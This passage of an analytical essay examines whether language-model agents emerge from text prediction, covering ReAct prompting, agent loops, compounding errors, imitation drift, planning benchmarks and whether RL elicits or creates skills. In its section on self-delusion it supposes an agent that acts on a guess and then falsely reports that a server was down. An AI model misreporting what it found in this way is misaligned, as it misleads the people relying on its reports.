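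### What prompting achieved in 2022

Yao and colleagues gave PaLM-540B, a base model from Google, examples to imitate. Their method, ReAct, differs from earlier prompting of agents mainly by including thoughts as well as actions in the examples. The examples were easy to write, since people just did a task and typed out what they were thinking.

ALFWorld has six kinds of chore. For each kind, the researchers wrote three examples and put two of them in the prompt, which allows six prompts, counting different orders. Across 134 new games, the best prompts solved 71%, and the average was 57%. BUTLER, a system trained to copy 100,000 expert runs for each kind of chore, solved at most 37%.

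In WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million products, the agent had to find and buy a product that matched a customer's description, such as a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for under $140. Given one example, ReAct met every requirement 40% of the time. A system trained on 1,012 human shopping sessions succeeded 29% of the time, and adding reinforcement learning on more than 10,000 further instructions didn't improve that rate. Human experts succeeded 60% of the time.

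This is good evidence for premise 2, since PaLM was a base model and nobody had trained it to do chores or go shopping. But BUTLER was a fairly weak baseline. Yao and colleagues mention in a footnote that other researchers trained GPT-2, a much smaller model than PaLM, on just 3,553 ALFWorld tasks and got far better results than BUTLER did. They left this system out of the comparison because it was trained on all six kinds of chore together. Prompting still needed far fewer examples than training GPT-2, but it may have performed little or no better.

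The results also depended on model size. On questions that required Wikipedia lookups, versions of PaLM with 8 and 62 billion parameters did worse with ReAct prompts than with any of three simpler kinds of prompt. After training on 3,000 successful runs, they did better with ReAct than with the alternatives, and the trained 8-billion-parameter model beat the untrained 62-billion-parameter model with every kind of prompt. Perhaps training gave the smaller models an ability they had lacked. Or perhaps they already had most of it and the prompt didn't bring it out, in which case premise 2 is false for them even if premise 1 is true.

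### Do the exemplars give away the solution?

Verma and colleagues argue that ReAct's success depends mostly on its exemplars. In Yao's experiments, the exemplars always showed the same kind of chore as the new task. Verma and colleagues repeated the ALFWorld test with four commercial models from 2023 and 2024, which solved between 23% and 57% of the games with matching exemplars. When both exemplars showed a different kind of chore, success fell to between 0% and 7%, even though the chores share up to 80% of their actions. One model solved 52% of games with a matching exemplar, but only 9% when the exemplar showed how to put away one object and the task was to put away two.

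Verma and colleagues tested how much the content of the thoughts mattered by replacing the thoughts in the examples with a stock phrase unrelated to the task. Three of the four models did about as well as before or better, but Claude 3 Opus fell from 57% to 30%. The researchers conclude that the models were mostly retrieving and adapting a solution from the prompt.

A defender of premise 2 could reply that a predictor should treat exemplars as evidence. If both exemplars are about examining an object under a lamp, the rest of the document probably is too, and the model continues it accordingly. On this view, the prompt brought out the wrong behaviour, and the failure doesn't show that the model lacked the right one. The exemplars also can't contain the whole solution, since they don't show where anything is in a new house.

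This reply is only partly convincing. A competent person who had written up two chores and then received a different one wouldn't carry on as if nothing had changed, so a model that predicted competent people well shouldn't either. The exemplars don't reveal where the spray bottle is, but they give the order of the steps, which is much of what we'd want an agent to work out for itself. For the models that Verma and colleagues tested, prompting took little data only for someone who already knew how to do that kind of task.

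A June 2025 study by Gupta and colleagues suggests that later models depended less on examples but still benefited a lot from them. They tested GPT-4o on AppWorld, a simulation of nine apps for things like email, payments and shopping. With no demonstration, the agent completed 35% of the tasks. One fixed, handwritten demonstration raised this to 51%. The researchers then built a library of demonstrations by letting the agent attempt practice tasks and keeping the 141 solutions that passed an automatic check. When they picked the two demonstrations that together best suited each new task, the agent completed 66%.

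The improvement was larger on stricter measures. Reliability, the share of tasks the agent completed in repeated runs, was 20.8 percentage points higher with the two selected demonstrations than with the fixed one. Robustness, the share of scenarios in which it completed all three variants of a task, was 23.2 points higher. These figures compare two demonstrations with one, so they overstate the effect of selection alone. With one selected demonstration, reliability rose by about 17 points and robustness by about 14.

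Each extra demonstration added around 100,000 tokens to a task. The loop sends the whole prompt to the model at every call, so the model processes a demonstration of about 8,000 tokens again at each of a dozen steps. Examples that need no training can therefore still use a lot of compute if an agent uses them often enough.

Gupta and colleagues also ran tests on harder tasks involving apps that appeared in none of the demonstrations. On these tasks, selected demonstrations beat the fixed one by only 5 points, compared with 15 on the ordinary tasks. So much of the benefit of a well-chosen example seems to come from its similarity to the task, as Verma and colleagues would expect, but some of it carries over to unfamiliar situations.

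### How thin a loop can be

The best-known minimal agent today is mini-SWE-agent, which fixes problems in software. According to *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025), its core loop is 100 lines long, and its only tool is bash, a standard program for controlling a computer by typing commands. The maintainers of SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tests, describe the setup as "just a simple ReAct agent loop". Their first version extracted commands from the model's ordinary text, as ReAct did, but the second has the model request each action in a fixed format.

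The loop is enough for some difficult work. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports results on 500 real problems from public software projects, where an attempt succeeds if the repaired program passes a set of tests. Claude Opus 5 solved 97% of them in a loop called mini-SWE-agent, and the prompt only had to describe the task. Another model, Command A, solved 8% in the same loop, so nearly all the difference must come from the models.

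More elaborate programs don't seem to add much on this benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 89% of the problems in mini-SWE-agent and 86% in Claude Code, its developer's own agent program. GPT-5.5 solved 83% in mini-SWE-agent and 76% in OpenAI's Codex. But the runs in the developers' programs cost less than half as much and took about a quarter of the time, so those programs may have been more economical rather than worse. In Gupta and colleagues' study, a more complicated agent that divided the task into parts before starting also did worse than the simple loop, probably because it planned before it had looked at anything.

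Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark because the leading models now solve almost all of it. Models may also have seen some of the solutions during training, since the problems come from public projects. DeepSWE, which the research group Epoch AI tracks, also uses mini-SWE-agent but avoids this problem with 113 longer tasks that people wrote from scratch. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports mid-2026 scores of 70% for GPT-5.5, 58% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 5% for Gemini 3 Flash, which had solved 75% of the problems on the older benchmark. A loop that is good enough for one model to do long tasks can leave another unable to do most of them, even when both do well on shorter ones.

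The loop can be this simple partly because so much software already exists for it to use. A bash command can search thousands of files or run all of a program's tests, and the result comes back as text. An agent that has to use a phone app or a robot arm needs more machinery to turn what it sees into something the model can read, and to turn the model's output into movement. Gao expected this and thought many methods would work. Where a good text interface exists, premise 3 is clearly true, and the loop takes almost no engineering work.

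These coding results are much weaker evidence about premise 2. The models at the top of the table had all gone through post-training, and AI companies have spent a great deal on training their models to act. That training may have done what exemplars did for PaLM, or it may have taught the models things that no prompt could have drawn out of them. A fairer test of the original argument would be to run a recent base model in the same 100-line loop with a few exemplars and count how many of the 500 problems it solved.

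## Whether skill at single steps carries over to long tasks

An agent that takes each step well may still fail a task with hundreds of steps. According to premise 4, a model good enough at single steps will also manage long tasks. Much of the dispute over this premise stems from a simple calculation.

### How errors add up

Suppose that a task has n steps, that the agent gets each step right with probability p regardless of how the other steps went, and that a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of success is then pⁿ. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step completes 100 steps 37% of the time, and one that is 99.9% reliable completes them 90% of the time. The number of steps at which the success rate falls to s is

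H = ln s / ln p

For a success rate of one half, this gives 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 steps at 99.9%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that small gains in single-step accuracy can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can handle. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a model's score on a test of single steps, so progress may seem to have stalled, but the model can now handle tasks ten times as long. Each halving of the error rate roughly doubles the feasible length. A model that improves from 99% to 99.5%, then to 99.75%, then to 99.875% therefore gains less each time on the short test, while the length of the tasks it can handle grows exponentially.

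The assumption that one mistake ruins the task matters at least as much as the value of p. Programmers often mistype names and fix them when the program won't run. Suppose that at each step, an agent has a 1% chance of going wrong if it is on track, and a 20% chance of noticing and recovering if it is off track. In the long run it is off track for 0.01/(0.01 + 0.2), or about 5%, of the time, so it has about a 95% chance of being on track at the end, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000.

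Some mistakes are permanent. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at 1% of steps and can repair nine out of ten, but the tenth deletes the only copy of a file. It then makes a fatal mistake at 0.1% of steps, and its success rate falls to one half after about 693 steps. The rate of unrepaired mistakes limits how long a task an agent can complete, and that rate depends on the environment as well as the model. An agent editing a copy of a program that comes with good tests can recover from many more mistakes than one sending emails to customers.

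### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, made the best-known version of the pessimistic case. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) let e be the probability that each token takes an answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun concluded that models that write one token after another are "doomed", and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". The redesigned system would predict the results of imagined actions and search for the sequence that best meets an objective. Gao proposed much the same design in 2020, but with a language model making the predictions.

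Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but notes that it assumes that e is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that no error can be repaired. Miranda proposes comparing the formula with a model in which the system can recover from errors, for instance when a proof checker rejects a bad step and the model tries again. LeCun has acknowledged the independence assumption. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recounts an interview in which LeCun called it a strong assumption. A slide from September 2025, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, includes the words "assuming independence of errors".

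Another reply is that most tokens hardly matter. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, separate k "key" tokens, which depend on distant context, from the rest, which grammar and nearby words largely determine:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If a 1,000-token answer has 20 key tokens with a 1% error rate each, and errors elsewhere are negligible, it is correct 82% of the time. LeCun's formula, which applies the 1% error rate to every token, gives about one time in 23,000. But this reply to LeCun holds only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a finding that about 9% of tokens are key. If that share stays fixed, a 1,000-token answer has 90 key tokens and a 40% chance of being correct, and that chance still falls exponentially with length, though more slowly than in LeCun's formula. They suggest that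 the number of key tokens levels off because even a book rests on a limited number of decisions. This is plausible, but they haven't fitted their formula to data.

How far an error spreads also depends on the kind of text. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) models mistakes in code as mainly affecting nearby code, and contrasts this with poetry, where one early mistake can spoil the whole poem. The model seems right about a mistyped variable, but a bad decision about how a program stores its data can do as much damage as a bad first line in a poem.

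LeCun's formula holds for any process with a constant rate of fatal errors. It would apply equally to a person writing a long proof without rereading it, so it can't show that text predictors have a special problem. LeCun would also need to explain why predictors can't notice and repair their mistakes, or why one mistake makes them likely to commit more.

### Why imitation drifts

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) analysed systems that learn to act by copying an expert. Suppose a learner picks the wrong action with probability ε in situations the expert encounters. Its first mistake may put it in a situation the expert never encountered, which its training didn't cover. For example, someone who has learned to drive only by watching a car stay in the middle of its lane has never seen how to steer back from the edge of the road.

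In the worst case, the learner gets every later step wrong as well. A mistake at step t of T then costs T − t + 1 steps, and the first mistake comes at any given step with probability of about ε, so the expected loss is roughly

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εT²/2

With an error rate of 0.1% per step, the learner loses about 5 steps in a task of 100 but about 19 in a task of 200. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the general bound on this loss as T²ε, where T is the number of steps and ε is the error rate, and notes that in some problems the loss does grow with the square of the task's length.

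They also show when the setback from mistakes grows only in proportion to the task's length. If each mistake sets the learner back at most u steps, because a competent person could soon recover from it, and the learner's error rate is ε in the situations its own actions lead to, the total setback over T steps is at most uTε. Doubling the length then only doubles this limit. To achieve this, their method, DAgger, lets the learner act, asks the expert what to do in each situation it reaches, and adds the answers to the training data. It beat earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

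Later work is more encouraging for language models. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no algorithm can in general avoid quadratic growth in the learner's shortfall relative to the expert, even if it can query the expert. But the proof covers experts who follow a different rule at each step, so what the learner picks up at one step doesn't help at the next. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), Foster, Block and Misra study learners that, like language models, use the same parameters at every step and train on logarithmic loss. The shortfall grows only in proportion to the task's length if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. It needn't grow with length at all if the total at stake is fixed, as when a task simply succeeds or fails.

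Human writers don't always make the same choice in the same situation, and when an expert varies this way, the imitator's error can again grow with the square of the task's length unless mistakes are recoverable. The theory also mainly assumes that the learner can copy the expert exactly. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the imitator did no worse relative to the expert on longer tasks. Their results for text generation were similar but less clear-cut.

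A text predictor also has an advantage over the learner driver, because its training data includes many examples of people recovering from mistakes, such as forum threads about failed installations, bug reports and apologies. The drift should be worst in situations that people rarely get into or rarely write about.

### Mistaking an action for evidence

Imitation can also go wrong at the first step, if the expert knew something the imitator doesn't. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog, with the prize equally likely to be in either. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from records of what the expert opened and found.

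The model then has to choose for itself, without being told anything. Since the expert opened each box half the time, the model picks one at random, say box 1. But in the records, whoever opened box 1 knew that the prize was there. By Bayes' rule,

P(prize in 1 | opened 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The model now predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, although it has an even chance of finding a frog. It has treated its own guess as if it came from someone who knew where the prize was. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

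The remedy is to treat the action as an intervention, meaning something imposed from outside and not a choice the expert made with inside knowledge. The 1 and the 0 in the formula are the chances that an informed expert would open box 1, and they don't apply to a guess. Without them, only the original odds remain:

P(prize in 1 | do(opened 1)) = ½

The agent should still learn from what it finds in the box, but not from having opened the box. Applying the remedy requires knowing what causes what. If opening box 1 made the prize appear there, the action would be good evidence about where the prize is.

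This could affect a language agent. Suppose the training text includes many logs in which an engineer restarts a server because a colleague has just phoned to say it is down, but the logs don't record the call. An agent trained on these logs may guess "restart server B" and then report that server B was down. Describing the author as successful could make this worse. If the prompt says that the engineer found the fault at the first attempt, a good predictor will treat its first guess as correct. Ortega and colleagues make a similar point about systems that choose actions by conditioning on a desired outcome.

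The problem goes away if the prompt contains everything the expert knew, because the action then reveals nothing new. Ortega and colleagues note that observations are often rich enough to come close to this. The loop also helps, because an agent that opens the box and finds a frog then knows what was inside. The danger arises when the agent acts on a guess and the result doesn't show whether the guess was right.

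### Planning tests

Someone who doubts premise 4 could also say that models can't work out a long plan in the first place. The evidence for this was strong in 2022 and 2023. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested models on Blocksworld, an old planning problem in which the player stacks coloured blocks in a given order, moving one at a time and only from the top of a stack. The problems involved three to five blocks, and a program checked every plan.

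*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-3 solved 1% of 600 planning problems, InstructGPT-3, a version trained to follow instructions, solved 6.8%, and GPT-4 solved 34%. When the researchers replaced the names of actions and objects with misleading or random words, which makes no difference to an ordinary planning program, GPT-4 solved 4% or less when given one example. Training GPT-3 on 1,000 problems with solutions raised its score only to about 20%. People did much better than any of the models.

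Valmeekam and colleagues found that models were good at identifying possible actions, which is enough to write a plausible wedding plan, but bad at putting them in an order that works. This is a problem for the original argument, since GPT-3 was already a very good text predictor.

The scores have changed greatly since then. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp generated 360 new problems of eight kinds for *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), which now includes results for models from 2026. Some of the new problems have hundreds of blocks and plans of more than 1,000 moves, whereas the older tests had at most five blocks and needed at most 16 moves.

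| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner tested | 234 | 234 |

The models had no tools and had to write out the whole plan, so they got no feedback from the world along the way. One valid plan from GPT-5 had 1,729 steps.

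Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified the underlying problem despite the random names, which suggests that familiarity helped. But it never identified four of the eight kinds of problem, and on those four it solved only seven fewer problems than with ordinary names. Its performance also varied by kind of problem, and it solved 16 of 45 problems about planetary rovers, while an older conventional planner solved 34. The language models also used far more computing power than conventional planners, which ran on a single processor core for at most half an hour per problem.

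These results refute the claim that language models can't plan, but they give less support to the claim that models learn to plan just by learning to predict text. Corrêa and colleagues attribute GPT-5's large improvement over GPT-4.1 to training for problems that require reasoning, and all the high-scoring models write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

### Carrying out a given plan

An agent with a perfect plan can still make mistakes following it. To isolate these mistakes, Sinha and colleagues gave models a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that lists common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn the researchers name a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

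All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but the larger ones went much longer without a mistake. With step-by-step reasoning turned off, even the best model in the main experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. An agent with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would have about a 50% chance of getting through 69.

The models' accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns. When every earlier answer was correct, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100, so the length of the prompt wasn't their main problem. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted, the further accuracy fell. They call this self-conditioning, and larger models were no less prone to it. A record full of wrong sums is more likely to continue with another wrong sum,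 much as a blunder in an agent's history makes it more likely that the author is incompetent.

Models that reason before answering didn't have this problem. The accuracy of Qwen3's "thinking" versions at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations. Or the reason may be that they work out each turn without seeing their earlier reasoning. For models without reasoning, removing the earlier turns from the prompt also reduced the effect.

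The researchers then gave models many words at once and measured the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without writing out its reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could handle no more than six words, but R1, its reasoning counterpart, handled over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent and it never corrected any, it would have to get about 99.99% of steps right to reach that length.

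Adding numbers is an artificial task, and an agent with access to a computer could do it perfectly with a few lines of code. Each step has only one right answer, and the model has no chance to try something else. But Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including ALFWorld and WebShop, the household and shopping simulations on which Yao and colleagues tested ReAct.

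### Is there a constant failure rate?

On realistic tasks it is hard to say what counts as a step. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, uses the time a person would need instead. Working from tests by METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human work. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying substance:

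S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

where T₅₀, the half-life, is the length of task that the agent completes half the time. If an agent has an even chance of finishing a day's work, it has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. Demanding reliability shortens the tasks a lot. An 80% success rate requires tasks about a third as long as T₅₀, 90% requires about a seventh, and 99% about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose half-life was 59 minutes, the formula predicts 19 minutes at 80%, and METR's estimate was 15.

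Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks, that failing any one subtask fails the whole task, and that agents were bad at recovering from mistakes. People's success rates fell more slowly as tasks got longer. They completed about half the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed 6% of twelve-hour tasks, but they completed over 20%.

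In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. A new analysis had fitted a more flexible curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ), in which s sets the time scale and k determines whether the failure rate falls during the task (k below 1), stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k above 1). The estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. An agent with k = 0.6 would complete 20% of tasks four times as long as its half-life, compared with 6% under a constant rate, but it would do worse on short tasks. With a half-life of one hour, it would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about three seconds, compared with 52 seconds under a constant rate. The three-second figure is not a reliable estimate, because Ord notes that another curve fits the data equally well and gives a very different answer at 99%.

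But the failure rate may only appear to fall, because a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern even if the rate is constant within each task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of failure per minute, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The success rate for the whole set initially falls by 5.5% per extra minute of task length. For tasks of around 30 minutes it falls by only 1.5% per extra minute, because nearly all the successes at that length are on easy tasks. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that plots of success rate against task length can't rule out even a failure rate that *rises* within each task.

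Zhao gets around this by looking at repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate within each task is constant, two runs of a 30-minute task should both succeed as often as one run of a 60-minute task. For five leading models in METR's older data, both runs succeeded more often than that, which suggests that the failure rate rises as the task goes on. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The method also assumes, among other things, that longer tasks aren't harder per minute. Zhao says a rising rate could mean that errors compound, as with self-conditioning, or just that difficulty for the agent grows faster than the time a person needs. Researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths to distinguish between these explanations.

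### What better prediction can fix

Even perfect prediction would not prevent self-delusion. A perfect predictor of the expert's records should be certain that the prize is in whichever box the author opens, and more training on those records would only make a model more certain of this. Self-conditioning is similar, because a record full of mistakes probably does continue with more mistakes. In both cases the prediction is correct, and the problem comes from using it to choose actions.

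Agents are still possible despite both limits. A developer can put the missing facts in the prompt, let the agent check its guesses, and remove failed attempts from the history, all without a new model. It takes more work to train a model to treat its own actions as interventions, or to produce correct answers regardless of its history.

The other failures do shrink as models improve. Larger models make fewer mistakes per step and handle long prompts better. The number of steps an agent can complete depends so strongly on its error rate that modest improvements in that rate can raise the number from ten to a hundred. Better prediction only partly solves drift. A better predictor makes fewer first mistakes and has probably learned more about recovering from them, but it can't learn to recover from situations that nobody has written about.

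Premise 4 is too strong if it means that anything good at single steps will be good at long tasks. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect at one addition but usually failed within 15 additions. The premise looks right if it means only that long tasks become feasible once errors are rare enough and the agent can notice and fix most of them. By 2026 the best models met that condition on many tasks, though all of them had extensive post-training.

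## Whether later training creates agency or draws it out

If pretraining supplied nearly all of the competence of today's agents, and post-training only made them show it reliably, the argument needs only a small amendment to say that drawing agency out of a predictor takes some training as well as a prompt. But if post-training is what teaches models to act, developers have to put separate work into creating agency, and conclusion 1 is doubtful.

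### What repeated attempts reveal

Researchers usually try to tell these cases apart by letting a model attempt the same problem many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds in 0.5% of attempts looks useless on an ordinary test. Yet its pass@64 is 1 − 0.995⁶⁴, or about 27%, and its pass@1000 is about 99%. In practice, researchers make n attempts, count the c successes, and work out how often a random selection of k attempts would include at least one success:

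pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

Suppose training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 0.5% to 90%. The model could already solve the problem given enough attempts, so training has elicited an ability by making a rare behaviour common. Training would have created the ability if the untrained model could never have solved the problem, but no experiment can prove that it never could. A model with a 0.1% success rate, for example, has a 37% chance of failing 1,000 times in a row. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) therefore asks about "effective" support, meaning that successes are common enough to turn up within a feasible number of attempts.

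### Whether one success in 200 counts

For a programmer with a good set of tests, a model that succeeds once in 200 attempts more or less has the skill already, because the programmer can run it a few hundred times and keep whatever passes. Someone who wants an agent to negotiate a lease can't send the landlord 200 emails and keep the best one. Agents often work where attempts have consequences and nothing checks the result. A high pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds) can therefore make a base model look like a much more useful agent than it is.

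A model that finds a 1,000-token solution once in 200 attempts is less than 0.01 bits per token short of finding it routinely, by the measure Gao used for text quality. Drawing tokens at random would fall short by far more, so nearly all of the solution comes from the predictor.

Because errors compound, a low success rate on a whole task can also hide moderate skill at each step. An agent that succeeds 0.5% of the time on a ten-step task that allows no mistakes may be getting each step right 59% of the time. Such an agent has some idea of how to do every step but is unreliable.

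Training may still fail to find a skill that the model shows only rarely. In GRPO, a common form of RL, the model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. If all the attempts fail, none is above average and the model learns nothing from them. With groups of eight, about one group in 25 contains a success if the success rate is 0.5%, and about one in 12,500 if the rate is one in 100,000. Qu classes both a one-in-five and a one-in-100,000 success rate as cases where RL amplifies something already there, but notes that they are very different problems for exploration.

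It seems fair, then, to say that a model already has a skill it shows once in 200 attempts, if this means that a practical amount of training can bring the skill out. But the original argument needed a few examples in a prompt to be enough, and for such a skill they aren't.

### Mathematics, where base models catch up

The best-known evidence for elicitation comes from mathematics. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that RL had trained to produce correct answers. The RL-trained models did better with one or a few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one problem set, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts.

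RL can make a model more likely to solve a problem on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve over many attempts. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a set on any attempt, and RL raises that chance to 90% for six problems in ten but lowers it to zero for the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 54% of the problems on average, compared with 5% for the base model. But the trained model can never solve more than 60%, and the base model is expected to exceed that after 18 attempts per problem. Yue and colleagues saw a similar pattern during one training run, in which the model's success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while its pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, steadily fell.

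They also checked whether the base models were just guessing. On 25 very hard questions that a base model had answered correctly at least once, people read the working and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The pattern was the same for programming, where guesswork almost never gets a program past all its tests, but the starting models in those experiments had already been through post-training. The base models were given no examples in their prompts and often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical answers, so a good prompt might have drawn out more correct ones.

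In a comparison of several RL methods, the share of problems a base model solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) stayed more than 40 percentage points above the share the trained model solved in a single attempt. RL was still far from making the model reliably solve every problem the base model could occasionally solve.

By contrast, training a small model on solutions written by a stronger one raised the small model's success rate no matter how many attempts it was given. So post-training can add abilities, at least when another model already has them.

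Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reply that pass@k counts right answers reached by bad reasoning as successes. They counted an attempt as successful only if an AI judge also approved the reasoning. By this measure, an RL-trained model with 32 billion parameters beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The objection is serious for mathematics problems with short answers, which a model may guess in hundreds of attempts. However, the judge was a small model, and it would have exaggerated the gap if it was harsher on the base model's untidy writing.

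Wen and colleagues also prove that rewarding a model only for correct answers tends to reward correct reasoning. Suppose good reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time, bad reasoning gives it 20% of the time, and a quarter of a model's attempts use good reasoning. The average score is then 0.375, so good reasoning usually scores above average and bad reasoning below it, and GRPO makes good reasoning more common. The proof assumes that the model already produces some good reasoning, so it doesn't show that RL can supply good reasoning to a model that has none.

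### New abilities at the edge of old ones

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) investigated when RL does more than amplify existing abilities by controlling everything their models read. They pretrained small models, with 100 million parameters, on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. RL on problems within this range made the models more reliable but didn't raise pass@128. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, did raise it. This training also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model could hardly ever solve. RL on problems of 17 to 20 operations worked less well, because the model had too few successes to learn from.

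In another experiment, they varied how often pretraining problems used a particular setting, such as a school. When 0.1% or less of the data used that setting, RL failed to carry the model's skills over to it. At 1%, RL succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations, so the model needed only a little earlier experience of the setting for RL to build on.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers repeat the process, each time choosing problems at the edge of what the model can now do. This makes elicitation harder to distinguish from creation. Each round amplifies something the model could already do occasionally, but after ten rounds the model may be solving problems that the original base model would not have solved in a million attempts. Yue and colleagues' curves show how far particular training runs got, and RL may be able to go further.

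Combining known skills is the hardest case and the one most like building an agent, because an agent may be able to do every step of a task but never put the steps together. Qu found that small models could reliably perform each part of an invented task yet gained nothing from RL, because they never happened to produce a complete solution. RL began to work after a modest amount of training on combined tasks. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports the same for chains of algebra problems. A model that had first imitated solutions to two-part problems could learn problems of three to five parts through RL, but without those examples RL brought no improvement. Earlier, Yuan and colleagues found that RL could teach models to combine functions they knew only separately, so examples of combined tasks may not always be necessary.

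Outside guidance can help when RL stops improving a model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems a model can barely solve or can't solve, gives it a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies RL. This raised pass@256 above the base model's in three model families. Without such guidance, RL seems poor at producing new methods. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that RL raised a model's score on one kind of geometry problem by nearly 70 percentage points, from 13%, but left scores near zero in most tests that required a new strategy.

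### Learning to search

Mathematics problems may be a poor guide to agents, because the model gets no new information while solving them. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, April 2026) argues that RL does create new abilities when a model has to act several times and use what it finds. The study measured PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt may include up to T rounds of searching. More attempts can't always make up for fewer rounds. For example, to give the nationality of a film's director, an agent usually has to look up the film before it knows whose nationality to look up.

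The researchers started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, and put it in a ReAct loop with a search tool. They trained one copy by RL on 200 questions, rewarding only correct answers. They trained a second copy to imitate one worked solution to each of the same questions. Half of the questions needed two independent searches, and half needed a second search based on the result of the first. Each model then made 64 attempts at each of 300 new problems, with up to five rounds of search where searching was possible. The table gives the number of problems, out of 100 of each kind, that each model solved at least once.

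| Kind of problem | Before training | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, with no search tool | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the questions with dependent searches, the RL-trained model solved five problems that the starting model did not, and failed one that the starting model solved. Its advantage grew with the number of attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. On a single attempt, it did slightly worse than the starting model, at 33.5% against 36.3%. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL made the model a little less reliable but able to solve problems that had been out of reach.

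The differences are too small to support that conclusion. If each of the six changes had been equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22% of the time. Imitation raised the mathematics score by five problems even though the training included no mathematics, so a change of four or five problems may mean very little. The starting model may also have been able to solve some of the five "new" problems, because a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will fail all 64 attempts about half the time.

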